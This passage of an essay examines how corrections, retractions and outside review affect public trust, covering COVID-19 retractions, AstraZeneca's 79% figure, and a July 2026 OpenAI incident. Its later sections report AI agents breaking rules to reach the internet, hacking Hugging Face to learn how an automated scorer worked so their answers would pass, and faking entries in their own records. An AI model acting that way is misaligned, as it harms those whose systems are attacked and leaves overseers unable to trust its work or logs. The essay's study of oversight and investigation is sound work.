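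A retraction rate of 8 in 10,000 was still too low, since editors often take years to retract a paper. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025) reported more than 500 COVID-19 retractions on the site's own list by May 2025. *The Lancet* retracted the Surgisphere paper on hydroxychloroquine after thirteen days, but the journal that published the Marseille study of the same drug did not retract it until December 2024, more than four years after publication.

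A high retraction rate may also mean that more people were checking. In *Comparison of the Characteristics of COVID-19 and Non–COVID-19 Retractions*, Shi, Abritis and colleagues compared 140 retracted COVID-19 studies with 397 on other medical subjects. Editors or authors had withdrawn 82% of the COVID-19 studies within six months, compared with 58% of the others. The median time to retraction was 29 days for preprints and 139 days for journal articles. If one AI developer publishes ten corrections in a year and another publishes none, the second may be more accurate, may have published less, or may not have been checked.

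### Corrections that never arrived

By January 2022, other papers had cited those 212 retracted ones 2,697 times. But that total includes citations from before the retractions, and half of it comes from the hydroxychloroquine paper in *The Lancet*. Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz, an Australian epidemiologist, and colleagues therefore read 1,036 citations of the 53 retracted papers that reported clinical findings. In 86% of them, the citing scientists neither mentioned the retraction nor raised any doubt about the work. Of the citing papers with a known submission date, 48% were submitted after the retraction, one of them 640 days after. Without the *Lancet* paper, the share of uncritical citations rose to 91%, so scientists mostly noticed the retraction that had been in the newspapers.

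Newspapers rarely update stories about papers that are later retracted. *We do the best we can with the information we have* (Iwaniec-Thompson, Sormanen and Thelwall, 2026) cites an analysis of news articles about COVID-19 papers that journals later retracted. Only 8% of the articles carried an update, and the updates seldom explained in plain language what the retraction meant for the original claims. Iwaniec-Thompson's team also interviewed ten British and ten Finnish journalists, none of whom had a systematic way of learning about retractions. They relied on luck, social media and friends, and many wanted software that would alert them when a journal retracted a paper they had covered. In Retraction Watch's *Why don't journalists circle back to cover retractions?* (2026), Iwaniec-Thompson adds that reporters may have only fifteen minutes to verify a story and that nobody pays freelancers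 to recheck an old one.

Preprints can also stay uncorrected after the journal version is retracted. Avissar-Whiting (2022), in *Downstream retraction of preprinted research in the life and medical sciences*, found 30 preprints on three large servers whose journal versions had been retracted. Only 11 carried a clear notice of the retraction, so someone who had saved a link to one of the other 19 might not have learned of it.

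Timing makes this worse. Northwestern University's *Flawed research not retracted fast enough to prevent spread of misinformation* (2022) describes a study that compared online attention to 3,851 retracted papers with attention to similar, unretracted papers. The retracted papers had received more attention after publication, both in the news and on social media. By the time of the retraction, people had largely stopped discussing the findings, so there was little attention left to reduce, and Daniel Romero, one of the researchers, concluded that "retractions come too late".

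*Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) links media attention to faster retraction, but also to more citations afterwards. Some of those citations probably came from scientists discussing the retraction, and the study could not establish cause and effect.

Authors can also republish a retracted paper in another journal. *Retractions of COVID-19-Related Research Publications During and After the Pandemic* (Mattoon, Casadevall and Fang, 2025) mentions a paper that questioned the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. The journal *Vaccines* retracted it in July 2021, and by 1 August its authors had published it in another journal.

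### Error or censorship

People who do hear about a retraction may not see it as the correction of a mistake. *They Only Silence the Truth* (Abhari and Horvát, 2025) examined how Twitter users discussed the two most widely shared of the retracted COVID-19 papers. One was the *Lancet* paper on hydroxychloroquine. The other, from October 2021, reported high rates of heart inflammation after vaccination. It relied on a US database that can't show that a vaccine caused a symptom, because anyone can submit a report. According to *How social media twists retracted COVID-19 papers, fueling mistrust in science* (Dolan, 2025), two people independently coded each of 1,723 tweets that linked to either paper, and a senior researcher settled their disagreements.

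After *The Lancet* retracted its hydroxychloroquine paper, nearly everyone who shared it on Twitter mentioned the retraction. But more than half of these tweets also questioned the motives behind the paper's publication, and 28% implied that the media, medicine or the drug industry was corrupt, according to SciComm Bites' *Retracted*. People who already supported hydroxychloroquine treated the retraction as proof that the paper had been an attack on President Trump.

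The vaccine paper got nearly the opposite reaction. Before the journal removed it, 99% of tweets about it shared its findings without criticism. Afterwards, its supporters either ignored the removal or called it censorship, and some took it as confirmation of the findings. One of the paper's authors publicly called the removal political.

So people accepted the retraction that suited their politics and rejected the one that didn't. Politics may not be the whole explanation, though, because the two journals also behaved differently. The *Lancet* authors explained why they were retracting. In their shorter account, *Controversial corrections* (2024), Abhari and Horvát describe how the other journal took the paper off its website within two weeks and left a note promising either to restore it or to explain its removal. Three years later it had done neither. Two papers are too few to tell how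 much of the anger was due to the missing explanation, but the *Lancet* case shows that a good explanation isn't enough to prevent talk of conspiracy.

Unexplained and badly documented retractions were common. In *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research*, Frampton, Woods and Scott (2021) examined the 46 COVID-19 articles that journals and preprint servers had retracted by 19 December 2020, and could determine how long retraction took for only 26.

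### What a correction does to trust

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of comparing two very different papers. The most informative one is about news. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues showed 2,862 Americans a mock Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a Canadian had become an executioner for the terrorist group ISIS. CBC had run a similar story in real life and retracted it. Participants then saw a second feed containing a retraction by CBC, a critic asking why it had relied on such an unreliable source, both, or neither.

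Among people who saw neither message, 63% thought the claim was at least somewhat accurate. The critic's tweet lowered that share to 53%, and the broadcaster's retraction lowered it to 19%. The table shows the effects on two four-point scales, relative to this group.

| What people saw | Accuracy of their belief | Trust in the broadcaster |
|---|---|---|
| The critic's question | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| The broadcaster's retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
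| The retraction first, then the critic | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| The critic first, then the retraction | +0.57 | −0.14 |

A loss of 0.11 is equivalent to 11 people in every 100 moving one step down the scale, for example from "a fair amount" of trust to "not very much". In standardised terms, the gain in accuracy was more than seven times as large as the loss of trust, which is a very good trade-off for the public.

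Admitting a mistake hurts the broadcaster more than staying silent. If nobody notices the mistake, silence doesn't reduce trust in the broadcaster. If a critic does notice, silence reduces trust by about 0.06 points, compared with 0.11 for an unprompted admission. Admitting the mistake before the critic spoke up didn't help either. These figures contradict Sandman's guess that exposure does twenty times as much damage as disclosure, but the critic in this experiment only asked a question, and more than half of the people who read it still believed the story. An exposé that proved both the error and the silence would probably reduce trust far more. The experiment also used a subject few people cared about and an outlet few Americans knew, and it measured trust within minutes.

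A company lawyer could reasonably cite this experiment as a reason to keep quiet. The case for correcting therefore has to rest on the interests of the people relying on the false statement. An organisation should commit to a rule on corrections before it has anything to correct. Rewards might also help. Retraction Watch has announced the Ctrl-Z Award, a prize for scientists who find and correct substantial errors in their own published work.

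How a correction is reported also affects trust in scientists, though only slightly. In early 2019 Yotam Ophir and Kathleen Hall Jamieson gave 4,497 American adults one of five articles. The articles covered a discovery, a scientist whose dishonest work had been retracted, an alarming rise in retractions presented as a sign that science was broken, scientists' efforts to fix such problems, and baseball. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the articles about problems reduced trust in scientists, and the one that presented science as broken reduced it most. All the effects were small, and support for funding science did not change.

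Ophir and Jamieson recommend telling the story of a failure together with the attempt to repair it. Their results suggest this works better for some readers than others. Among people who already trusted science, those who thought the articles about problems were typical of science were more likely to believe that it corrects itself. Among people who distrusted science, those who thought the articles were typical were less likely to believe this.

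Explaining a failure doesn't reliably restore trust. In five studies published in 2020, Tobias Wingen, Jana Berkessel and Birte Englich found that people trusted psychology less after learning that many of its findings had failed when other researchers repeated the work. The team then tried to repair that trust by describing reforms that had made research more transparent, explaining why so many findings had failed, and reporting that the success rate had since recovered. None of these made a statistically significant difference, although the team said its samples may have been too small to detect small effects.

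The newest experiment, *Explain Yourself* (de Vos, Iordanou and Chinn, 2026), is more encouraging. It randomly assigned 178 people to read science news with or without a correction, and with or without an explanation of why corrections are valuable. Corrections lowered readers' opinion of the author's expertise. The explanation raised trust in the article and its author and reduced some of the damage that corrections did to trust in journalism. But comparing two halves of a group of 178 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and the loss of trust in Freitag's experiment was 0.12. Somebody should repeat the 2026 experiment with a few thousand people.

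The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Wingen's team was trying to restore the reputation of a whole science after news of widespread failure, whereas de Vos's readers saw a correction to a news article and learned why publishing one is a good sign. An AI company correcting a single figure is closer to de Vos's case, while a company announcing that half of its safety tests were faulty would be closer to Wingen's.

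### A procedure for corrections

A good correction should tell people what has changed, what still stands, why the mistake happened and who should now act differently. The old version should stay visible, and the correction should go wherever the original went. The earlier invented company, whose AI agent put customers' records on a public web page, told customers who had not used the agent since 1 December that they didn't need to do anything. Suppose this turns out to be false. The company might write:

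> We are correcting yesterday's statement. We told customers who had not used our agent since 1 December that they did not need to do anything, and that was wrong. The agent began publishing records on 24 November. If you used it between 24 and 30 November, please replace your access key in your account settings today. As many as 310 more customers are affected, so the agent may have exposed as many as 1,210 accounts. If you have already replaced your key, you do not need to do it again. The page is still down, the agent is still off, and we still do not know whether anyone copied the records. We got the date wrong because we took it from the agent's own summary of its work. One of our engineers found the mistake last night in the web server's log. Yesterday's statement remains below, with the wrong sentence marked. We have emailed this correction to all 1,210 customers and to every reporter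 who contacted us.

The correction starts with the false reassurance because people relied on it. The company told the 310 customers they didn't need to act, so they didn't, and their keys stayed exposed for another day. A customer who reads only the first line needs to know that the company is withdrawing something it said. A press office would prefer to open with the engineer's good work or call the notice an "update", but that customer could then miss the withdrawal.

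The evidence for each step varies a good deal.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Say plainly that the earlier statement was wrong | Strong for accuracy: in the experiment by Freitag and colleagues, a retraction cut false belief from 63% to 19% |
| Explain the mistake and why you are correcting it | Mixed: some benefit in the small experiment by de Vos and colleagues, none found by Wingen's team |
| Say what still stands | Judgement |
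| Say who should now act differently | Judgement, in line with CDC's general advice to give people something to do |
| Keep the old version visible | Two cases on Twitter, where an unexplained removal fed claims of censorship |
| Send the correction wherever the original went | Observation: most citing papers and news stories ignored retractions, but nobody has compared ways of reaching people |
| Do it quickly | Observation: public attention had usually gone by the time of a retraction |

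Saying what still stands may be the most neglected of the untested steps. The UK government took about 5,000 deaths off its count, which had included anyone who died after testing positive, however long before and whatever the cause. That rule could count someone who recovered in April and was killed by a bus in July, while the new rule could miss a patient who died after five weeks on a ventilator. Neither count was exactly right, and a reader who heard only that the old one was too high could easily have concluded that officials had invented the deaths.

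If the old version stays visible, people can go on copying it. Iwaniec-Thompson suggests that publishers print "RETRACTED" across every page, and a company can similarly strike out the wrong sentence and put the right one beside it. If the old statement contained something dangerous, such as the location of an unfixed flaw, the company should remove that detail and say that it has done so.

Companies could also publish so many corrections that customers stop reading them. A misspelt name, for example, doesn't need an email to 1,210 people. A sensible rule is to notify everyone when a correction changes what people should do or believe about their own risk, and to list smaller changes, with dates, at the bottom of the page.

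The correction also has to reach people who used the original in their own work. After Elgazzar's ivermectin preprint was withdrawn, for example, Hill's team had to retract the pooled analysis that had included it. After an AI incident, regulators may have used a developer's figures in a briefing, or other companies may have changed their settings because of them. The developer should keep a list of the organisations it sends each finding to. This is easy to do at the time, but the list would be very hard to reconstruct a month later.

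### The MIT paper on AI and materials discovery

AI research has already had a retraction of sorts, for a paper that never reached a journal. In late 2024 a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a preprint, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large American company that had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in its laboratory in random order. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Newspapers covered the result widely because hardly anybody had measured how AI affects working scientists' output, and two of MIT's best-known economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it.

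In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials research raised doubts about the paper with Acemoglu and Autor. The two economists couldn't resolve the doubts and asked MIT to investigate. On 16 May MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. The author had not withdrawn the preprint, so the server withdrew it at MIT's request. Retraction Watch headlined its weekly round-up with the news the next day.

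MIT was right to say publicly and without hedging that nobody should rely on the paper, instead of just letting the preprint disappear. But it didn't say what was wrong, citing student privacy law and its own policy. Readers who had quoted the 44% figure could not tell whether the company had run the experiment or the data came from somewhere else. The vaccine paper was removed with just as little explanation, which set off claims of censorship. MIT's silence did little visible harm, probably because no political movement had adopted MIT's paper, but an institution shouldn't count on that. MIT could perhaps have said whether the company had confirmed that the experiment took place, which need not have involved the student's records.

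The paper was a study of AI's effects, not an AI incident, and no one was in danger while the doubts went unresolved. But a similar sequence of events would be familiar after an incident. A finding that suited many people spread for months because people with good reputations vouched for it, until an outsider with the right expertise asked an awkward question. The outsider succeeded partly because they could ask an institution that had some authority over the author and did not depend on the result being true.

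### Company posts have no editor

Findings that an AI developer publishes on its own website have no equivalent of the journal system for corrections and retractions. When a reader finds an error in a journal article, an editor who didn't write the article decides what to do about it. If the paper is retracted, guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, call for a notice that gives the reason, identifies who is retracting the paper and links to the original. The notice then goes into databases, including Retraction Watch's, which holds more than 59,000 retractions, and software can warn anyone who tries to cite the paper.

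A developer writes and edits its own posts, and often only it holds the data. It can rewrite or delete a post without marking the change, and no database would record this. Some developers do more than they have to. Anthropic, for example, has added dated lists of changes to some of its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. But when OpenAI changed its account of the July 2026 attack, no outside editor oversaw the revision.

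The law does little to make companies correct what they have said. California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and many statements made early in a crisis will be both. The more common problem will be that a company makes an honest statement, later learns it is false, and leaves it online.

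A developer could supply most of what is missing by making a few promises in advance, though nobody has tried them in a crisis. It could send every statement about an incident to an outside archive on the day of publication, so that anyone can compare versions. It could name the people entitled to demand a correction, such as outside reviewers and the organisations the incident harmed, and promise to answer them in public within, say, seven days. If it refuses a correction, it should publish the request and its reasons. The reviewers should also have the right to publish a correction themselves if the developer won't.

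Companies will object that rivals and campaigners could flood them with demands, so the list of people entitled to an answer should be short. A harder objection is that admitting an error may create evidence for a lawsuit, so lawyers will want to delay every correction until they have read it. Regulators could help by giving lighter penalties to companies that correct errors promptly. They could also keep the archive, since they will already be receiving developers' incident reports.

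Adopting rules like those of journals will not make developers honest. Journals often follow their own rules badly, as the unexplained retractions of 2020 show. But when a journal removed the paper on vaccines and heart inflammation without giving a reason, Abhari and Horvát could cite the guidelines it had ignored. Someone who notices that a developer has quietly changed a figure has no such guidelines to cite, and may be unable to prove that the old figure was ever published.

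## Speaking when the company involved holds the evidence

A company can slant or quietly change a figure as long as nobody else has seen the data. When AstraZeneca announced its American vaccine results in March 2021, eleven people outside the company knew that newer data were less favorable, and they objected the same day.

### AstraZeneca's 79%

AstraZeneca's press release of Monday 22 March, *AZD1222 US Phase III Trial Met Primary Efficacy Endpoint in Preventing COVID-19*, put the vaccine's efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 at 79%, based on 141 cases among 32,449 volunteers. The trial had a data and safety monitoring board, a group of outside experts who see the results while a trial is running so that they can recommend stopping it if the treatment does harm. The company doesn't know who received the vaccine and who received a placebo until the board advises it to look.

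Late that Monday the board wrote to AstraZeneca that the company had released the figure "most favorable for the study" instead of the most recent and complete one, according to Fortune (2021). A few hours later the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a US government agency, published a statement that the company "may have provided an incomplete view of the efficacy data" (quoted in Gale, 2021).

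The Nation Thailand's *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data* (2021), a republished *Washington Post* article, explains the objection. The 79% figure came from cases up to 17 February. The board had already called it "unstable" because many possible cases still needed a ruling on whether they were COVID-19. With data up to 16 March the figure was 75%, and it could have dropped to 69% depending on how 33 unresolved cases were decided.

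AstraZeneca had a defence. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the board had approved the earlier analysis the Friday before and told the team to keep the newer cases in mind. The team looked at them, decided they would hardly matter, and didn't say in the press release that the figure might change. Neither the board nor the agency called the company before going public.

The company then reviewed 49 more cases in two days, a job that normally takes weeks. AstraZeneca's *AZD1222 US Phase III Primary Analysis Confirms Safety and Efficacy* (2021) gave a revised efficacy figure of 76%, with a range of 68% to 82%, and warned that 14 undecided cases could still change it.

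The later cases were less favourable than the small drop of three points suggests. Twice as many volunteers received the vaccine as the placebo, so an efficacy of 79% with 141 cases implies about 42 cases in the vaccine group and 99 in the placebo group. At 76% with 190 cases, the split is about 62 to 128. The 49 added cases therefore split roughly 20 to 29, and those cases alone would mean an efficacy of about 66%. The new range includes the old figure, and so few cases could split that way by chance, but a reader on 22 March had no indication of them.

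*Durability of protection and immunogenicity of AZD1222*, a later analysis of the same trial, found an efficacy of 67.0% by the end of July 2021. New variants and fading protection may explain much of the drop, so the lower figure doesn't show that the board was right in March.

### Why the check worked

AstraZeneca couldn't withdraw the board's access, whereas Surgisphere could refuse access to its reviewers. The US National Institutes of Health had appointed the board's members to review all the vaccine trials that the government supported, and American public money was paying for this one.

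It also helped that the claim was a single number. AstraZeneca had specified in advance how it would calculate efficacy and that it needed at least 75 cases for an interim analysis and 150 for the main one, so anyone with the data could check the press release in an hour.

A public agency then had to be willing to speak, which was unusual. Stephen Evans, a drug safety expert in London, told reporters that monitoring boards sometimes disagree with investigators, but usually in private, and he called the public statement unprecedented. If NIAID had followed custom, people would have learned of the objection only through the leaked letter.

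The statement did some harm. Anthony Fauci, who ran NIAID, said on television that the vaccine was probably very good but that the affair cast doubt on it. Angela Rasmussen, a virologist, feared that some people would now refuse every COVID-19 vaccine. Adrian Hill, one of the Oxford scientists who developed the vaccine, called the board's behaviour extraordinary. The following week Fauci said he hadn't questioned the company's data, although his agency's statement seemed to do so.

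A phone call on Monday evening might have led to the same revision without the alarm. But the board and the company had already been arguing about the data for weeks, so a call might also have led to a long negotiation over wording while the 79% figure spread worldwide. A reasonable rule is to give the company a few hours' notice but no veto.

### Results by press release

A press release can be an acceptable way to publish a result. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* recounts that in June 2020 the RECOVERY team announced in a press release that dexamethasone saved lives, and the chief medical officers of the UK nations recommended the drug four hours later. Some scientists criticised the team for not waiting, and the team answered that too many people were dying. The team was in a better position than AstraZeneca to take that risk because its researchers weren't selling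 the drug and their preprint followed within a week.

*Quality of Pharmaceutical Industry Press Releases Based on Original Research* warns that press releases often omit basic data about a study and that editors usually don't confirm what is in them. It adds that companies may have different motives than journals for issuing them.

AstraZeneca's earlier announcements also caused confusion. In November 2020 the company and Oxford reported that their vaccine was 62% effective in one group of volunteers and 90% effective in another, who had received a half dose first. Oxford's lead scientist presented the half dose as a deliberate comparison, but the next day AstraZeneca's head of research told Reuters that the Oxford team had "underpredicted the dose by half". The vaccine worked, but many people remembered the confusion about the trial.

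Two months earlier the trial had stopped because a volunteer fell ill. The company refused to give journalists details, citing the volunteer's privacy. Its chief executive then described the symptoms to investors on a private call, and the remarks leaked. Privacy was a good reason to say little, but investors had no better claim to the information than the people deciding whether to volunteer. A developer dealing with an AI incident will be tempted in the same way to brief shareholders or big customers first.

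Outside scrutiny may make press offices more careful. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* found that press releases on health research overstated causal claims less often after a published study exposed the habit. The timing may have been a coincidence.

### Whether declaring an interest helps

The easiest remedy is for speakers to declare what they stand to gain, but in most experiments that lowers trust. Lacasse and Leo (2011), in *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, randomly gave hospital clinicians one of two descriptions of an invented antidepressant study. Those told that the lead researcher had several financial conflicts rated the study 31% less credible than those told there were none, and were much less likely to recommend the drug.

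*Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* summarises earlier experiments with the same result, and notes that larger sums reduce trust further. Yet patients who learned of such conflicts seemed almost as willing to join a trial as those who did not. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, alleging that a scientist had a conflict of interest changed people's view of the scientist's claim, but calling the scientist sloppy or badly educated did not.

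Disclosure can also reduce trust in people who have nothing to disclose. After the United States began publishing drug companies' payments to doctors, Americans trusted their own doctors less, whether or not they knew of any payment, according to *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, a survey of 1,388 adults.

Disclosing a conflict of interest sometimes raises trust. *'You feel like you've been duped'*, a British study of how doctors declare their interests, describes American research in which patients received a letter about their doctor's conflicts. Average trust didn't change, but about a fifth of those who remembered the letter three months later said they trusted the doctor more. In an experiment it also describes, a doctor disclosed a conflict while advising against a test that would have earned a fee. Trust went up, presumably because the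 advice cost the doctor money.

The clinicians in Lacasse and Leo's research read about the same study in both versions, so the disclosure gave them only a reason to be wary. Some wariness is justified, since company-funded drug trials favour the sponsor's product more often than other trials do. Many people are already wary without being told to be. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* reports a 2023 survey in which 70% of American adults expected scientists not to publish a finding that went against the interests of the organisation running the study.

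It would be more useful for a statement to disclose which outsiders have seen the company's records, who paid them, and whether the company could edit what they wrote. Noting that an AI developer sells AI adds little, because readers already know that.

### July 2026: what OpenAI knew and what the public heard

The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July. The dates inside OpenAI come mostly from the reports it published on 26 August.

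| Date | Inside OpenAI | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team notices an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules | Nothing |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to a test of the agents' hacking skills, and advise that the test can go on | Nothing |
| 5–7 July | Staff take a compromised system offline, tell its maker about the flaw, and resume testing | Nothing |
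| 16–17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19–21 July | An alert leads staff to the agents; they link them to Hugging Face a day later | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| 28–29 July | The review continues | OpenAI adds details, including four accounts that the agents used on other services, and names its outside investigators |
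| 5 August | | OpenAI tells a security conference that agents had been using message boards since May |
| 26 August | | OpenAI publishes 37 pages, and METR and Redwood Research publish 91 |

Once OpenAI made the connection, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the day after. The delay came earlier, when people in different parts of the company each saw something odd but nobody connected what they had seen. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hugging Face's notice probably helped OpenAI make the connection by giving staff a known attack to compare with their own evidence, which is a good reason for victims to publish before they know who attacked them.

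OpenAI did well in its post of 21 July to call its findings preliminary and promise more, and later to add dated updates at the top of the page. The post was also selective. OpenAI truthfully wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but the discovery came six days after the attack had ended, and the post didn't mention the signs in May and June. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a blunter social media post by Sam Altman, the chief executive, about a "significant security incident".

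The post also said the agents had broken in to steal the answers to their test. OpenAI had been investigating for about two days, and this explanation turned out to be incomplete at best.

Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies were demanding more details sooner, that OpenAI's president had avoided journalists' questions the day before, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. Fortune (2026) also compared Hugging Face's 23-page account with the seven bullet points that OpenAI had added to its post. The full report appeared 36 days after the admission. That wait is defensible for a complicated incident, but OpenAI chose to leave people without a date, which it could easily have avoided by following the CDC's advice on scheduled updates.

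Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that, as of 26 August, OpenAI hadn't published the exact instructions it gave the agents and hadn't answered a question about them. Forlini also noted that OpenAI's report contained less technical evidence than Hugging Face's.

### What the outside investigators could see

For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use to analyse the records.

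Their most important finding was that the agents, which already had a way to produce the answers, attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that their answers would pass as honestly earned. But OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check they were trying to get past. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, also describes this, but still names looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident.

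The investigators also found that about 7% of the agents' records contained entries that the agents had faked as an experiment. The faked entries they found were small and obvious, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Unlike blood samples in a vaccine trial, AI agents can alter the records used to study them, so investigators of an AI incident and companies that quote their own logs have to consider whether the agents did so.

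On 28 July METR published a list, summarised by The Decoder, of what investigators need after such an incident. The next day METR agreed terms with OpenAI, and readers can compare those terms with the list.

| What METR wanted | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete records of the incident | About 1,300 agents' records and the contents of the main message board, which OpenAI retrieved for them |
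| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| To search the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |

OpenAI said that it had also cut off its own researchers' access to the research model. The agreed scope was seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident, its plans to prevent another, and the later intrusion into its own systems. Six of the questions resembled ones METR had proposed. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That was a fair question, though of the seven, its answer did the company the least harm. The answer was largely yes, because many of the tasks were impossible.

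OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It cut some context about how the main model was trained and limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from over a hundred in their private version. In return, the investigators could describe these terms and state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had cut anything important without saying so, and they wrote that it hadn't.

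Critics replied that no other industry would call this independent. They are right, because OpenAI controlled the access, the scope and the publication, and could decline to invite the same people next time. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the manufacturer helps the National Transportation Safety Board gather facts, but the board writes the analysis and publishes it without needing the manufacturer's consent.

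Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some judgement calls during drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions. I find that easier to believe because they chose to disclose the concern, though readers can't tell which sentences it affected.

The argument for accepting such terms is that without them the investigators would probably have had no access in August. No law obliged OpenAI to let anyone in, and METR wants other companies to follow OpenAI's example. The access also improved during the work. For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they had nearly 1,200, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. OpenAI had originally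 planned for two days, and a report written then would have used less than a quarter of the records.

Six days was still far too short for people to read the evidence. Most records ran to a million tokens (word fragments) or more, which is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading. Reading 1,300 such records would take one person more than thirty working years. The investigators relied instead on GPT-5.6 Sol, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", Axios reports. Having another company's model read the records as well would have been an obvious safeguard.

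### Playing a danger down and playing it up

OpenAI's post of 21 July has traces of both kinds of commercial bias, playing the danger down and advertising the model.

OpenAI's post was titled "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Someone who read only the title wouldn't learn that one partner's software had broken into the other's systems. The post stressed that the company had deliberately switched off safeguards that its products have. Yet it also described an "unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and ended by encouraging security teams to apply for access to the models, which is odd in an apology. The invitation may have been sincere, since defenders need good tools and Hugging Face itself received access, but it could also serve as marketing.

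OpenAI also changed its description of the main model. On 21 July it called it "an even more capable pre-release model", which sounds like an upcoming product. A week later it explained that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. The first wording may have been due to haste, but it made the company look good and alarmed the public.

Readers can't see a company's motives, so they do better to ask how often it would make the same statement if the truth were different. Suppose half of all incidents are minor, and companies describe 90% of the minor ones and 60% of the serious ones as "limited". Hearing "limited" from a company then raises the chance that an incident is minor only from 50% to 60%. If an outsider with full access would use the word for 90% of minor incidents and 10% of serious ones, hearing it from the outsider raises the chance to 90%. These figures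 are invented, but the same reasoning applies when a company that benefits from impressing people calls something "unprecedented".

By this standard, OpenAI's most believable statements are the embarrassing ones, such as its admission that staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. A company inventing a flattering story would have left that out. The claim that most needs checking is that the safeguards in OpenAI's products would have detected the incident, because customers care about it most and it was outside the investigators' scope. The investigators thought one of the missing safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they didn't test this.

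In the disclosure research, people trusted the doctor who advised against a profitable test because the advice went against the doctor's interest. A developer that warns about its own model appears to be doing the same and will probably earn the same trust, but it hasn't given anything up if the warning also advertises the model. A warning deserves extra credit when the company also gives something up to act on it. OpenAI reported delaying some of its most advanced training runs after the attack, which is better evidence of concern than strong wording.

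Companies can be biased by things other than profit. AstraZeneca had agreed to sell its vaccine at cost during the pandemic, but after months of bad press it still chose the more favorable efficacy figure.

### Remedies in December 2026

Three kinds of remedy are available, and none yet gives the public what the monitoring board gave it in 2021.

New York's reporting law doesn't take effect until January 2027, and it is far from clear that it, or the rules in California and the EU, would have covered the July attack. Only one of California's triggers doesn't depend on harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents faked records to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could argue for months over whether that qualifies. It is doubtful that the EU's duties cover a research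 model that nobody outside the company could use.

The deadlines would also have made little difference after 20 July, since OpenAI went public faster than any of these laws requires. They might have mattered earlier if a law had counted the activity that staff noticed on 27 June as reportable. New York's 72-hour deadline would then have fallen on 30 June, eleven days before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, and California's 15-day deadline on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. Legislators who want early warnings therefore need to make near misses reportable and shorten the deadlines.

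California's law exempts incident reports from public records requests, and from 2027 the state will publish only an annual summary without names. This encourages companies to be frank with officials, but it leaves the company as the only one speaking publicly about an incident.

METR had already documented 44 cases in which developers' agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It wants companies to log such cases and open the worst to researchers, who would lead the investigation or review it in depth. In December 2026, researchers still need a company's invitation to do this. Cotra told Axios that the industry needs rules "enforced uniformly and fairly". Such rules would also keep a company that opens its records from looking worse than a rival that doesn't.

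Congress could provide such rules, but had passed none by early December. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would make developers of the most advanced models submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over information on request. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

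A standing board for each large developer would copy the vaccine arrangement more closely. A public body would appoint the members before any incident, and they would sign confidentiality agreements, as trial monitors do. They would have direct access to logs and staff, and could publish a short objection to any company statement after a few hours' notice. This proposal is an inference from one pandemic case, and nobody has tried it with AI.

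Such a board couldn't verify a whole incident in a day. A vaccine trial answers one planned question with a few hundred cases, whereas the July attack left more than 70,000 messages and files, with no plan for reading them. But the board could check narrower claims. If its members had seen a draft of the 21 July post, they could have asked when anyone at OpenAI had first seen agents behave this way, and how the company knew what the agents were trying to do. They should have been able to answer the first question in an afternoon with the incident records. The answer to the second was that OpenAI didn't yet know what the agents were trying to do.

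## Applying the lessons to the encryption warnings of December 2026

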